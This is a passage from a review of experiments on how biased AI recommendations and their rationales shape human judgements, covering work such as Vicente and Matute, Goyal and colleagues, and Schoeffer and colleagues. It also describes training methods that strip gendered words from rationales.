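This time, no two of the five groups differed significantly in fairness, either for the matched pair or for all ten listings. People who had seen the high-bias model's predictions, with or without highlights, did not bid significantly less fairly than people who had never used AI. The increase in unfairness that came with the highlights also disappeared.

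This result doesn't rule out a small after-effect. The five groups averaged about 90 people each. The researchers also drew the second set of listings at random from a larger pool, so different participants judged different listings, which made the comparison less precise.

### Errors that continue without AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, did find an after-effect, but in a very different task. They asked people to diagnose an invented disease, "Lindsay Syndrome", from pictures of tissue samples, each with 2,500 dark and light cells. Half of the participants learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the opposite rule.

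A fictitious AI labelled each sample "positive" or "negative" and gave no reasons. It was right about every sample except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong. The correct answer for those samples was still visible in the picture, and people without AI rarely got them wrong.

The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people followed the wrong labels. Students who had the AI's help misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples with wrong labels, compared with 0.69 for students without it.

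The second experiment, with 199 participants, added a phase in which everyone worked alone. In the third, 197 participants completed one phase with AI and one without it, in either order. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples with 40% dark cells.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
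| Third | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people who had used the AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it. Their error rate fell by about half in the second experiment but hardly changed in the third. People who first practised alone made as many mistakes with the AI as people who had used it from the start. In the third experiment, 80.7% of participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice.

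People also applied the AI's bias to new cases. In the phase without AI, Vicente and Matute included five samples that had no correct answer because they contained equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 for people who had not. In the third experiment, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65.

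Participants followed the wrong advice on only about a third of the relevant samples, far less often than people followed severe bias in the hiring experiment. These samples gave people a clear reason to disagree with the AI, whereas the job candidates were equally qualified. Error rates varied widely between participants, so the averages probably combine some people who adopted the AI's rule with many who made few such mistakes.

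Vicente and Matute suggest that the after-effect occurred either because people had stopped examining the samples carefully and needed time to start again, or because they had learned a new rule from the AI. The third experiment supports the second explanation, because errors did not fall significantly as people continued to work alone. The results for the ambiguous samples support it too. If people had only needed time to start concentrating again, they would have had no reason to prefer the AI's answer when neither answer was right.

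### Biased judgements before the AI answers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) also found that people can learn an AI's bias, but most of their evidence comes from judgements people made while still using the AI.

In one experiment, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were sadder or happier on average. Half of the sets were sadder and half happier. An initial group called 53.08% of the sets sad. A neural network trained on their answers amplified this slight bias and called 65.33% of new sets sad.

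A new group of 50 people first judged sets without the network and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged more sets with the network, and for each one they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They called 56.3% of these sets sad in their initial answers. They couldn't have been copying the network's answer, because they hadn't seen it yet for that set, so they must have acquired a general tendency to answer "sad".

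The tendency to call sets sad grew with practice. It was barely visible in the first 50 sets, where people called 50.72% sad, but in the last 50 they called 61.44% sad. When people exchanged answers with other people instead of the network, their bias did not increase significantly.

In another experiment, participants estimated the percentage of moving dots that went to the right, and a biased algorithm gave answers that were about 25 percentage points too high. The 50 people who used only this algorithm became 5.03 points more biased towards the right in their own estimates.

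A final experiment tested for bias after exposure to AI had ended. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had produced portraits of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Participants first saw photographs of six people of different races and genders and chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the AI-generated portraits and repeated the task. White men received 32.36% of the choices before the portraits and 38.20% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share was 28.42% before and 27.28% afterwards. One hundred people took part, and the difference between the groups was significant.

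None of these experiments tested rationales, because participants saw the AI's answers or images but not the reasons for them. The increase in the last experiment was measured soon after people saw the portraits, and Glickman and Sharot write that more research is needed to find out how long such effects last. Vicente and Matute also tested people in the same session. The evidence therefore shows that a bias can briefly outlast the AI's help, but not that it lasts for days or months.

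### Why did the bias persist in some experiments?

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found no after-effect. Participants did not learn whether their bids had succeeded until the end, so they couldn't tell whether the AI's patterns were useful. They also used the AI for only ten listings, which may have been too few to learn from.

Lack of feedback alone probably can't explain the difference. Vicente and Matute don't mention any feedback during their main task either, and people still learned the AI's mistakes. The effect of feedback could also depend on whether the bias is useful. Feedback would have revealed that the AI was wrong in the tissue task, but it might have made the racial pattern look profitable in the rental market, because Black hosts tended to charge less.

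The amount of exposure is a better explanation. Vicente and Matute's participants worked with the AI on 60 samples in the second experiment and 40 in the third, and ten of these had wrong labels. Wang and colleagues' participants saw only five listings from Black hosts while they had the AI's help. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces also supports this explanation, since the bias hardly showed in the first 50 trials and then grew. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied the amount of exposure while keeping the task the same.

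People may also learn more from an AI when a task is new to them. Nobody had experience with the invented disease, whereas most people know something about accommodation prices. Wang and colleagues also showed their participants typical New York prices before the task. Novelty can't be necessary, though, because people in the image experiment already had ideas about what financial managers look like, and their choices still changed.

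Beliefs about race may have protected participants in the rental experiment from lasting bias. Participants without AI bid about equally for Black and white hosts' listings. Once the AI was gone, people who considered racial discrimination wrong may have returned to equal bids. People have no similar moral objection to misjudging the colour of cells. The image experiment did involve race and gender, but guessing who is likely to hold a job may feel less like discrimination than offering someone less money.

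What people believe about AI also matters. In the last 50 trials, Glickman and Sharot's participants called 61.44% of sets sad when they knew the network's answers came from an AI, but only 55.28% when they were told the answers came from another person. In Vicente and Matute's first two experiments, people who considered the AI more accurate made more of its mistakes, but the third experiment did not show this link. A later study with the same task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, reports that a warning reduced the after-effect.

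The rationales probably don't explain the different results. Wang and colleagues found no significant after-effect in the groups that saw highlights or in the groups that didn't. Reasons might still strengthen an after-effect where one exists, for example by stating the AI's rule so clearly that people remember it. Researchers could test this by adding reasons to the AI's labels in the tissue task and comparing people's later errors with those of people who saw only the labels.

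## Do readers notice the bias, and does noticing help?

Readers often notice when a rationale cites gender, but they tend to miss bias that works through a proxy. Noticing bias doesn't help them tell the AI's mistakes from its correct recommendations. In an experiment on loans, rationales made participants accept fewer women, even when participants recognised that the model was unfair. In an experiment on biographies, rationales that cited gender made errors more equal between men and women, but no less common.

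### The hope that readers will correct the bias

Many supporters of rationales see them as a safeguard. If a model rejects an applicant because she is a woman, the rationale should reveal this so the reader can override the recommendation. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, quote a similar view from Dodge and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that explanations work by "enabling people to identify and address fairness and other issues".

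Dodge and colleagues mainly tested whether people notice such issues. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in Dodge's study, comparisons with similar cases helped people see when a model treated cases inconsistently. General descriptions of how the features influenced decisions made people more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to consider it fair. These findings concern people's opinions of a model. To address the unfairness, readers must also override the recommendations that are wrong because of the bias and leave the others alone.

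### Loans with direct and indirect bias

Goyal and colleagues studied both questions with 350 people in the United States. Participants used an AI prediction to help them predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applicants came from the lending website Prosper, and participants saw five real features of each, such as loan size and occupation.

American lenders aren't allowed to consider gender, so the data didn't include it. The researchers assigned each applicant a gender so that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women had repaid on time. Some participants saw this gender, and the model used it directly. Others instead saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college and so served as a proxy for gender.

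Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, so the parity ratio was 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. Under American guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

Some participants also saw a rationale, a chart with a blue bar for each feature that favoured the applicant and a red bar for each that did not. The researchers calculated the bars from the model's weights, so the chart was faithful for the features it displayed, but it omitted nine others that the model used. The researchers did not mention fairness before this phase.

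The table shows how people who were given rationales differed in their decisions and opinions from people who weren't. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| Gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Women accepted | −13 points* | −7 points* |
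| Men accepted | −4 points | 0 points |
| Parity ratio | −0.13* | −0.10* |

People who saw a red bar next to "female" were much more likely to recognise that the model was unfair, yet they accepted fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. A red bar next to a women's college also led people to accept fewer women, but it didn't change how fair they thought the model was. The proportion of positive predictions for each gender was the same with and without rationales, so the rationales caused the difference. In the rental experiment, too, highlights that revealed the host's race seemed to make bids less equal.

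Knowing that AI can be biased doesn't seem to be enough to spot the bias. In the survey *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 89% of respondents recognised that AI can be biased, but only 41% could confirm that they had encountered it, and 37% were unsure.

### More accurate but less fair

The rationales also increased accuracy, by about 4 percentage points when the model used gender and 2 points when it used university. This was partly a consequence of how Goyal and colleagues constructed the data. They couldn't know whether an applicant with an invented gender would have repaid, so they estimated the probability from the applicant's real features x and gender g:

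P(repaid | x, g) ∝ P(repaid | g) · P(repaid | x) / P(repaid)

The sign ∝ means the result must still be scaled so that the probabilities of repaying on time and late add up to 1. Suppose half of all applicants repay on time, and an applicant's real features suggest a 60% chance of doing so. The formula lowers this to 50% for a woman and raises it to 69% for a man. A participant who adopted the model's bias would therefore tend to score higher on accuracy.

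A lender could face the same conflict with real data. If past borrowers' repayments differed by gender, using gender would make the lender's predictions more accurate, but the law prohibits it. Participants did correct some of the bias, since their decisions were fairer than the model's predictions in every condition, but they corrected less of it when they had a rationale.

### Telling people about the bias

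After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model had failed the 80% test, accepting women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some of the participants who saw universities also received a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others were told only that models can discriminate through unexpected features, for example by race through postcodes. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

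The next table shows how decisions changed after these disclosures. Changes in the acceptance of women are in percentage points, and an asterisk again marks a significant change.

| Model used | Disclosure | Women accepted, no rationale | Women accepted, with rationale | Parity ratio, no rationale | Parity ratio, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Model's bias | +6 | +8* | +0.09 | +0.09 |
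| University | Model's bias | +3 | +7* | +0.04 | +0.10* |
| University | Model's bias and colleges' link to gender | +8 | +10* | +0.06 | +0.16* |

Only participants who had rationales as well as disclosures changed their decisions significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people who had only the disclosures lacked the information to overturn particular predictions. A reader who knows that the model penalises women's colleges still can't tell how much this mattered for one applicant, whereas the size of the bar in the chart shows how much it did.

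The evidence for this is weaker than the reported statistical significance suggests. When the model used gender, the parity ratio rose by 0.09 with or without rationales. The groups without rationales were smaller (45 to 51 people, compared with 68 or 69), so a change of the same size was less likely to be significant. Everyone also received some disclosure, so part of the change may have come from practice.

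The disclosures mostly undid the harm that the rationales had caused. When the model used gender, the parity ratio differed by only +0.01 between people who had neither rationales nor disclosures and people who had both. When it used university, the difference was −0.03 with the basic disclosure and +0.03 with the full one. None of these differences was significant. People who had both were much better at recognising that the model was unfair, at least when it used gender or when they knew which colleges were associated with women, but their decisions were no fairer.

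Participants who saw no rationales could also recognise the unfairness without acting on it. After learning about both the bias and the colleges, they rated the model 0.42 points less fair and were 16 percentage points more likely to cite unfairness as a reason for disagreeing, but their parity ratio did not change significantly.

Participants' written comments suggest some reasons. Many acknowledged the bias against women's colleges but answered "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreement with the AI. Others had trouble remembering which colleges were coeducational. One participant, who had been told only that models can discriminate through unexpected features, suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to find discrimination in the charts.

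### The same recommendations with different reasons

Schoeffer and colleagues kept the recommendations identical and changed only the words in the rationale. They asked 600 people to decide whether the subjects of 14 biographies from BIOS were professors or teachers, and paid a small bonus for each correct answer. In these data, men made up 55% of the professors and women 60% of the teachers.

The researchers trained two simple models on separate vocabularies. One used 543 task-relevant words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used 214 words that are highly predictive of gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". They then selected biographies for which both models made the same recommendation with similar confidence.

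One group of participants saw only the recommendations. The other two groups also saw LIME highlights from one of the models, with words pointing to "professor" in blue and words pointing to "teacher" in orange. In one woman professor's biography, for example, the task-relevant highlights marked "research" in blue and "students" in orange.

The AI was wrong about six of the 14 people. It recommended "teacher" for three women who were professors and "professor" for three men who were teachers, so all its errors matched gender stereotypes. It was right about three female teachers, three male professors, one female professor and one male teacher.

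Participants were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with task-relevant highlights and 58.0% with gendered highlights. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.260). All three figures were close to 57.1%, the score a participant would get by accepting every recommendation.

The highlights did affect how fair people thought the AI was. Participants rated its fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when they saw task-relevant words and 2.54 when they saw gendered words. The AI's recommendations were equally fair or unfair in both cases because they were the same, so participants were basing their ratings on the highlighted words.

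People shown gendered highlights acted on this judgement by overriding more of the AI's recommendations than people shown task-relevant ones. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points. People who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. But overrides that corrected mistakes and overrides that introduced them rose at about the same rate, so the more suspicious readers were no better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

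### How a sensible rationale can pass on an error

Consider an invented biography: "She leads research on early reading. Her students work with children in classroom projects across Ohio." The woman is a professor of education. Suppose a model that uses only task-relevant words adds up these weights, where positive numbers favour "professor":

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| research | +1.2 |
| students | −0.7 |
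| children | −0.6 |
| classroom | −0.5 |
| Total | −0.6 |

A logistic regression, the type of model that Schoeffer and colleagues used, turns the total s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Here the probability of "professor" is 35%, so the model recommends "teacher". The reader sees one blue word and three orange ones, all about the woman's work. The rationale is faithful and has no gendered words, so the reader has little reason to object.

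If she were a professor of physics, "children" and "classroom" would probably not appear. The total would be +0.5, which gives a probability of 62%, and the model would correctly recommend "professor". If women are more common among professors of education than among professors of physics, the model will misclassify women more often than men, even though every word it uses is relevant to the job.

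The method that Schoeffer and colleagues used to choose task-relevant words doesn't rule this out. A word qualified if, for both men and women, it was more common in the biographies of professors or teachers than in those of any other occupation, even if it wasn't equally common in men's and women's biographies.

In the experiment, task-relevant highlights widened the gender gaps in error rates. Without highlights, participants mistook 58.9% of male teachers for professors, but only 39.9% of female teachers, a gap of 19.0 percentage points. They also mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors, a gap of 19.3 points. With task-relevant highlights, they mistook more teachers of both genders for professors, but the increase was larger for men. They also mistook fewer male professors for teachers, with much less improvement for women. Part of the change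 was therefore a general shift towards answering "professor".

### Why readers shifted the errors

Gendered highlights had the opposite effect. They reduced the gap in how often participants called professors "teachers" from 19.3 to 9.7 points, and also narrowed the gap for the reverse error. But overall accuracy didn't improve, so readers may not have been finding and correcting the biased errors.

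The gap can shrink without any skill on the reader's part. In the experiment, the AI recommended "teacher" for six women, three of whom were professors, and "professor" for six men, three of whom were teachers. Suppose a suspicious reader overrides two of these six recommendations for each gender at random, and accepts the other two recommendations in the set. On average, one of the two overrides for each gender will correct an error and the other will introduce one.

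| Result | Accept everything | Override four at random |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 8 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Women professors called teachers | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Men professors called teachers | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gap between women and men | 75 points | 17 points |

The reader has corrected the labels of one female professor and one male teacher, but has introduced errors for one male professor and one female teacher. The disparity has fallen sharply only because the errors now affect different people.

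Participants who saw gendered highlights mistook fewer women professors and slightly more men professors for teachers than participants who saw no highlights, although the changes for the two genders were only marginally significant. They were more likely to reject "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was a teacher.

A highlighted "she" shows readers that the model used gender, but it doesn't help them find the model's errors, because it looks the same in a female teacher's biography as in a female professor's. For that, they need information that differs between the two, such as whether the woman works at a university. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling readers directly about the system's fairness. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish (2026) tested a related idea, fairness explanations, on parole decisions.

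In normal use, indiscriminate overrides would probably also reduce accuracy. The researchers deliberately selected many errors, so half of the recommendations that matched a stereotype were wrong. If 90% of such recommendations were right, ten random overrides would correct about one error and create nine.

### Why did citing gender have opposite effects?

Rationales that cited gender made decisions less fair in the loan experiment but reduced disparities in the biography experiment. The experiments measured fairness differently, but people also responded differently, accepting fewer women as borrowers in the first and classifying more women as professors in the second.

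One possible explanation is that the loan rationales gave people other reasons to agree with the AI. The gendered model for biographies had access only to gendered words, so a reader who rejected those as evidence had no other support for the recommendation. In the loan experiment, gender was only one of the bars in the rationale, so a participant could object to it and still accept the prediction. One participant did, writing that the "negatives aside from gender still point towards being late".

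Some participants also counted the biased feature along with the rest. Goyal and colleagues describe one who agreed that a woman would repay late because she seemed to have more negatives than positives. Without the bar for gender, the positives would have outweighed them. Real rationales will often mix a biased reason with legitimate ones, so the loan experiment may be the better guide to how people use them.

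Neither experiment tested professionals making decisions with real consequences. The biography experiment also showed each participant only one kind of highlight, whereas an ordinary model might highlight "she" in one biography and "research" in the next.

### Reasons that help people agree

Goyal and colleagues suggest that rationales may help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of challenging it. Participants' comments about universities fit this explanation. Without rationales, participants relied on their own impressions, and one wrote that they had "never heard of Kenyon College". With rationales, some wrote that applicants from coeducational colleges had gone to a good college and those from women's colleges had not. The researchers had chosen liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so these opinions probably came from the colour of the bars.

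Even after being told that the model was biased, one participant replied that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Such comments show how some people reasoned, but the researchers did not count how often each kind occurred. Before the disclosures, people who generally trusted AI more made less fair decisions. They were also less likely to consider the model unfair when it used universities.

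### Reasons that match what people believe

A rationale may be especially persuasive if it matches the reader's existing beliefs. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, tested this with counsellors at a public employment agency in a European country. An algorithm rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for at least a year as low, medium or high. The counsellor could keep or change the rating, and then stated their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5.

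Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features that, according to SHAP, most influenced the algorithm's rating, while those at three other centres did not. The researchers used the final ratings to infer which features counsellors themselves considered important. The list included being over 56, receiving a social integration subsidy and having previously been unemployed for a long time.

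They then compared cases where SHAP's six features included many of these with cases where they included few or none. The effect of showing a matching rationale was

effect = (confidence with many matches − confidence with few matches, rationale shown) − (the same difference, rationale not shown)

Subtracting the second difference allows for the possibility that counsellors were more or less confident about such cases anyway. The effect was 0.28 points when the researchers compared at least four matches with none. It fell to 0.08 when the comparison group had at most one match, and to 0.03 when it had at most two.

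These effects are small, and they may be less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The researchers randomly assigned only six job centres, but their significance test treated the individual cases as independent. They also inferred counsellors' beliefs from ratings the counsellors made after seeing the algorithm's ratings, so some of those beliefs may have come from the algorithm.

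Higher confidence could still lead to unfair decisions. Wan and colleagues give the example of two job candidates whom an algorithm predicts will perform equally well. The rationale cites a PhD for one and a certificate from Coursera, an online course provider, for the other. An employer who believes in PhDs will feel surer about the first candidate and may hire that person.

Readers can also mistake a fact about the algorithm for a fact about the world. A rationale that lists "over 56" shows that age raised the algorithm's rating. A counsellor who already doubts that older people can find work may take that as independent evidence that age causes unemployment, even if both the counsellor and the algorithm learned the pattern from the same history of discrimination.

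Awareness of stereotypes may affect whether people trust biased systems. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which people who knew little about gender stereotypes were more likely to trust gender-biased systems.

### Many readers barely look

A rationale can't expose a bias to someone who doesn't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, discovered this problem by accident while studying trust. They asked people to predict whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Participants made an initial choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with a rationale, and then made a final choice. The analysis included 283 people.

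In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the rationales, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. The instruction was missed by 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases.

The researchers caution that the hidden instruction was a poor test of effort. It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read further. People who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer. They took the task seriously but didn't need to read every rationale to do it well.

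In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This makes it harder to rely on readers to catch bias. A recruiter who shares a model's bias will usually agree with its biased recommendations, and so will have the least reason to study the rationales that reveal it. The study did not test biased recommendations, so this is an inference from how people read rationales in general.

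Getting people to spend more time on a rationale may not solve the problem. Participants took about four times as long to make their final choice with a written rationale as with none, partly because text takes longer to read. Written rationales also made them more likely to change their minds when the AI disagreed. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read written rationales switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, but also in 73.3% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. People with experience of AI switched in 51.1% and 36.9% of these cases, so they were somewhat better at rejecting bad advice but also rejected about half of the good advice.

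## Can training take the bias out of rationales?

Training can keep obviously gendered words out of rationales with little loss of accuracy, and in some experiments it also made decisions fairer. Showing that the bias has gone is harder, because the remaining words may still reveal a person's gender. Most methods work only against biases that developers already know about, and teaching a model to cite sensible reasons doesn't reliably make its decisions fairer.

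### Penalising gendered words

After finding that their extractive rationales revealed gender almost perfectly, He and colleagues designed a method to prevent this. A model may still use a gendered word if it needs to, but it pays a penalty. The method has three steps:

1. A selector and a predictor learn to identify a person's gender from a biography. The selector gives each word a probability of belonging in the rationale for gender, which would be high for "husband" and low for "surgical".
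2. The researchers freeze this model, so its probabilities no longer change.
3. A second selector and predictor learn to identify the person's occupation. The researchers add a penalty for each word that the frozen model links strongly to gender.

The size of the penalty depends on a word's "energy", which increases with its probability of selection p:

e = −ln(1 − p)

Every word has a task energy, from the occupation selector, and a bias energy, from the frozen gender selector. The penalty for a word is

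D = e_task + (e_bias − A) if e_bias > A, and 0 otherwise

A is a threshold that the developer chooses. Training minimises the usual loss of an extractive model plus the sum of the penalties, weighted by γ.

Suppose "husband" has a gender probability of 0.9 and a task probability of 0.8, and A is 1. Its bias energy is −ln 0.1 = 2.303 and its task energy is −ln 0.2 = 1.609. The penalty is 1.609 + (2.303 − 1) = 2.912.

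Only the first part of this sum affects what the model learns. The gender model is frozen, so the 1.303 is a constant and drops out of the gradient used to adjust the model. The next table shows the penalty for words with the same task probability of 0.8 but different gender probabilities.

| Gender probability | Bias energy | Penalty | Part that training can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.916 | 0 | 0 |
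| 0.70 | 1.204 | 1.813 | 1.609 |
| 0.90 | 2.303 | 2.912 | 1.609 |
| 0.99 | 4.605 | 5.214 | 1.609 |

Training therefore discourages all words above a certain level of bias equally, whether their gender probability is 0.70 or 0.99. It doesn't discourage slightly gendered words, such as those with a probability of 0.60, however many of them a rationale contains. Multiplying the two energies instead of adding them would discourage more biased words more strongly, but He and colleagues did not test this.

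### Fairer predictions of occupation

The table compares the method with three alternatives on BIOS. The last column is a form of error-rate disparity. For each of the 28 occupations, the researchers calculated the share of men and the share of women whose occupation the model correctly identified, and took the difference. They then squared these differences, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

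| Method | Accuracy | Gender F1 | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no remedy | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.184 |
| Energy penalty | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.054 |
| Adversarial training | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.057 |
| Repeated removal of gender directions | 0.75 | Not reported | 0.095 |

Adversarial training trains the model against a second network that detects gender in the model's internal representations. The small gap it produced is weak evidence of fairness, because the model recognised only 36% of people's occupations. The energy penalty achieved a similar gap with almost no loss of accuracy, which is much better evidence. But the researchers don't report the gap for an extractive model without the penalty, so some of the improvement may have come from selecting words rather than from the penalty.

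Applying the penalty during training worked better than correcting for bias afterward. When the researchers trained an ordinary model and then selected words with low bias energy, accuracy fell to 0.70 and gender F1 fell only to 0.45.

The method also reduced gender F1 from 0.56 to 0.37 in toxicity detection, with no loss in performance. In a third task, the language model GPT-2 continued passages about people of four races, and the method had no measurable effect on race. A classifier identified the race in 62% of the texts with or without the penalty.

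### Has the gender information really gone?

The fall in gender F1 is less convincing than the narrower gap in error rates. He and colleagues measured F1 with a gender classifier that they had trained beforehand, without the new rationales. A classifier that relies on "she" and "husband" may fail once those words are missing, even if other words still reveal the person's gender.

The low score is itself a sign of this problem. With equal numbers of men and women, guessing at random gives an F1 of about 0.5. Answering "man" every time gives 0.67 for men and 0 for women, an average of 0.33. If He and colleagues averaged over both genders, a score of 0.38 suggests the classifier was giving nearly everyone the same answer.

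A classifier trained on the new rationales might do considerably better at identifying gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues' network could still identify most people's gender without names, pronouns or titles. The debiased rationales from He and colleagues keep about 65% of the words, which could include many similar clues.

Models trained to be fairer can still encode gender. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, applied five fairness methods to models that predict medical occupations. They then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the models' internal representations, using biographies from other occupations. These classifiers identified gender correctly 93.2% of the time for the ordinary model, and between 96.0% and 98.2% of the time for models trained with four of the fairness methods. Only the fifth method, which replaced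 names, pronouns and titles in the text with neutral ones, reduced accuracy, to 65.4%.

Something similar happened with images. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) examines classifiers that first detect concepts in a picture and then predict from those concepts. It reports that a retrained model seemed to leak gender "in a different way". Adversarial training balanced fairness and performance better than removing concepts did.

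At least inside a model, gender information can be removed well enough that new classifiers trained to find it do little better than guessing. In a test on BIOS reported in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of classifier trained from scratch on the altered representations identified gender correctly 54.3% to 56.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on occupations stayed between 73.3% and 75.4%.

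Removing more gender information can make a model less accurate at its main task. With one method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a stronger setting reduced accuracy at predicting gender from 56.8% to 54.0%, but it also reduced accuracy at predicting occupation from 68.5% to 54.2%. Both of these methods change vectors inside the model and don't give readers a less biased rationale.

The results show that the energy penalty removes the most obvious gendered words from rationales, but not how much information about gender remains. To find out, researchers would need to train a new gender classifier on the debiased rationales and compare it with one trained on random selections of the same length.

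### Letting users correct the rationale

He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find an unbiased replacement for a gendered word if the text doesn't contain one, and suggest involving people in such cases. In *InterFair*, Majumder, He and McAuley (2022) built a system for this on top of the same model. For each biography, users saw the predicted occupation and how much each word contributed to the predictions of occupation and gender. They could then comment in plain language, for example, "A person's name is unrelated to their profession."

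GPT-3, an early large language model, translated each comment into "high", "low" or "no change" for every word. The system then updated the word's bias score:

new score = α · old score + (1 − α) · user's score

The user's score is 1 for "high" and 0 for "low". If α is 0.5, a "high" raises a word's score from 0.2 to 0.6. The system then reduced the importance of biased words and made a new prediction, without retraining the model. The translation was fairly unreliable, since GPT-3 interpreted only 71.9% of test comments correctly even with 20 examples to follow.

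Ten people worked with 500 biographies. Some tried to reduce bias without changing the prediction, while others could also change a prediction that seemed wrong. The table gives the results for the better of two ways of updating the model.

| Setting | Accuracy | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 81.1% | 0.98 |
| Debiased model, no feedback | 80.1% | 0.38 |
| Feedback, prediction fixed | 80.1% | 0.30 |
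| Feedback, prediction could change | 85.2% | 0.33 |

Majumder and colleagues conclude that feedback can separate bias from useful information better than training alone. But the users could read the biographies, so the gain of about 25 correct predictions may reflect their knowledge of occupations. Ruling this out would have required a group that corrected predictions without seeing the rationales. The researchers also measured gender with a ready-made classifier, so the doubts about the earlier F1 scores apply here too.

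The system doesn't remember feedback, so users may have to make nearly the same correction for every biography. It also relies on users to recognise bias. The participants were aware of gender bias and had practised on ten biographies, whereas many people in the loan experiment missed the bias against women's colleges.

### Rationales that hold across groups

The energy penalty targets one trait at a time, so a rationale can still contain a word that harms another group. For a comment about refugees, He and colleagues' debiased model dropped "lip" from its rationale for toxicity but kept "homosexuals". They consider this fair, because the word often appears in homophobic comments. But a model that treats the word as evidence of toxicity may also flag harmless posts by or about gay people.

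Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, tried to prevent such errors with Chang and colleagues' method, which favours words whose link to the label is the same in every environment. The selector minimises

cost = L_i + L_reg + λ · max(0, L_i − L_e)

L_i is the error of a predictor that isn't given the text's environment, and L_e is the error of one that is. L_reg contains the usual penalties on long or scattered rationales. If L_i is 0.40 and L_e is 0.25, the selector's loss rises by 0.15λ because the words it selects predict the label differently in different environments.

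The data consisted of 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. In one version, the researchers used a word list to divide them into four environments: tweets with inoffensive words for minorities, offensive words for minorities, other offensive words, or none of these. In another, a separate model sorted the tweets by dialect, including African American English and white-aligned English.

The next table shows how often the models wrongly called non-toxic tweets toxic, depending on what the tweets contained.

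| Model | Overall F1 | Inoffensive identity words | Offensive identity words | Other offensive words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.7 | 8.4% | 81.0% | 63.4% | 16.9% |
| Listed words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3% | 78.6% | 61.7% | 18.7% |
| Word-list environments | 91.0 | 3.4% | 76.2% | 61.1% | 19.6% |
| Dialect environments | 91.0 | 3.4% | 71.4% | 57.9% | 14.0% |

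Both versions of the method wrongly flagged far fewer inoffensive tweets that mentioned minorities. Simply deleting the listed words more than doubled these errors. Chuang and colleagues suggest that no list can include every word that carries the bias.

The choice of environments affected how many errors the model made on tweets in African American English. The version based on the word list made more errors on these tweets than the standard model, while the version based on dialect made fewer. A developer who checked only identity words would have missed the extra errors from the word-list version.

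However, F1 on tweets with inoffensive identity words fell from 90.1 to about 86, even though false positives became rarer. The model must therefore have missed more toxic tweets, which may have left minorities less protected from abuse. Chuang and colleagues suggest that random variation and labelling problems may explain part of the drop.

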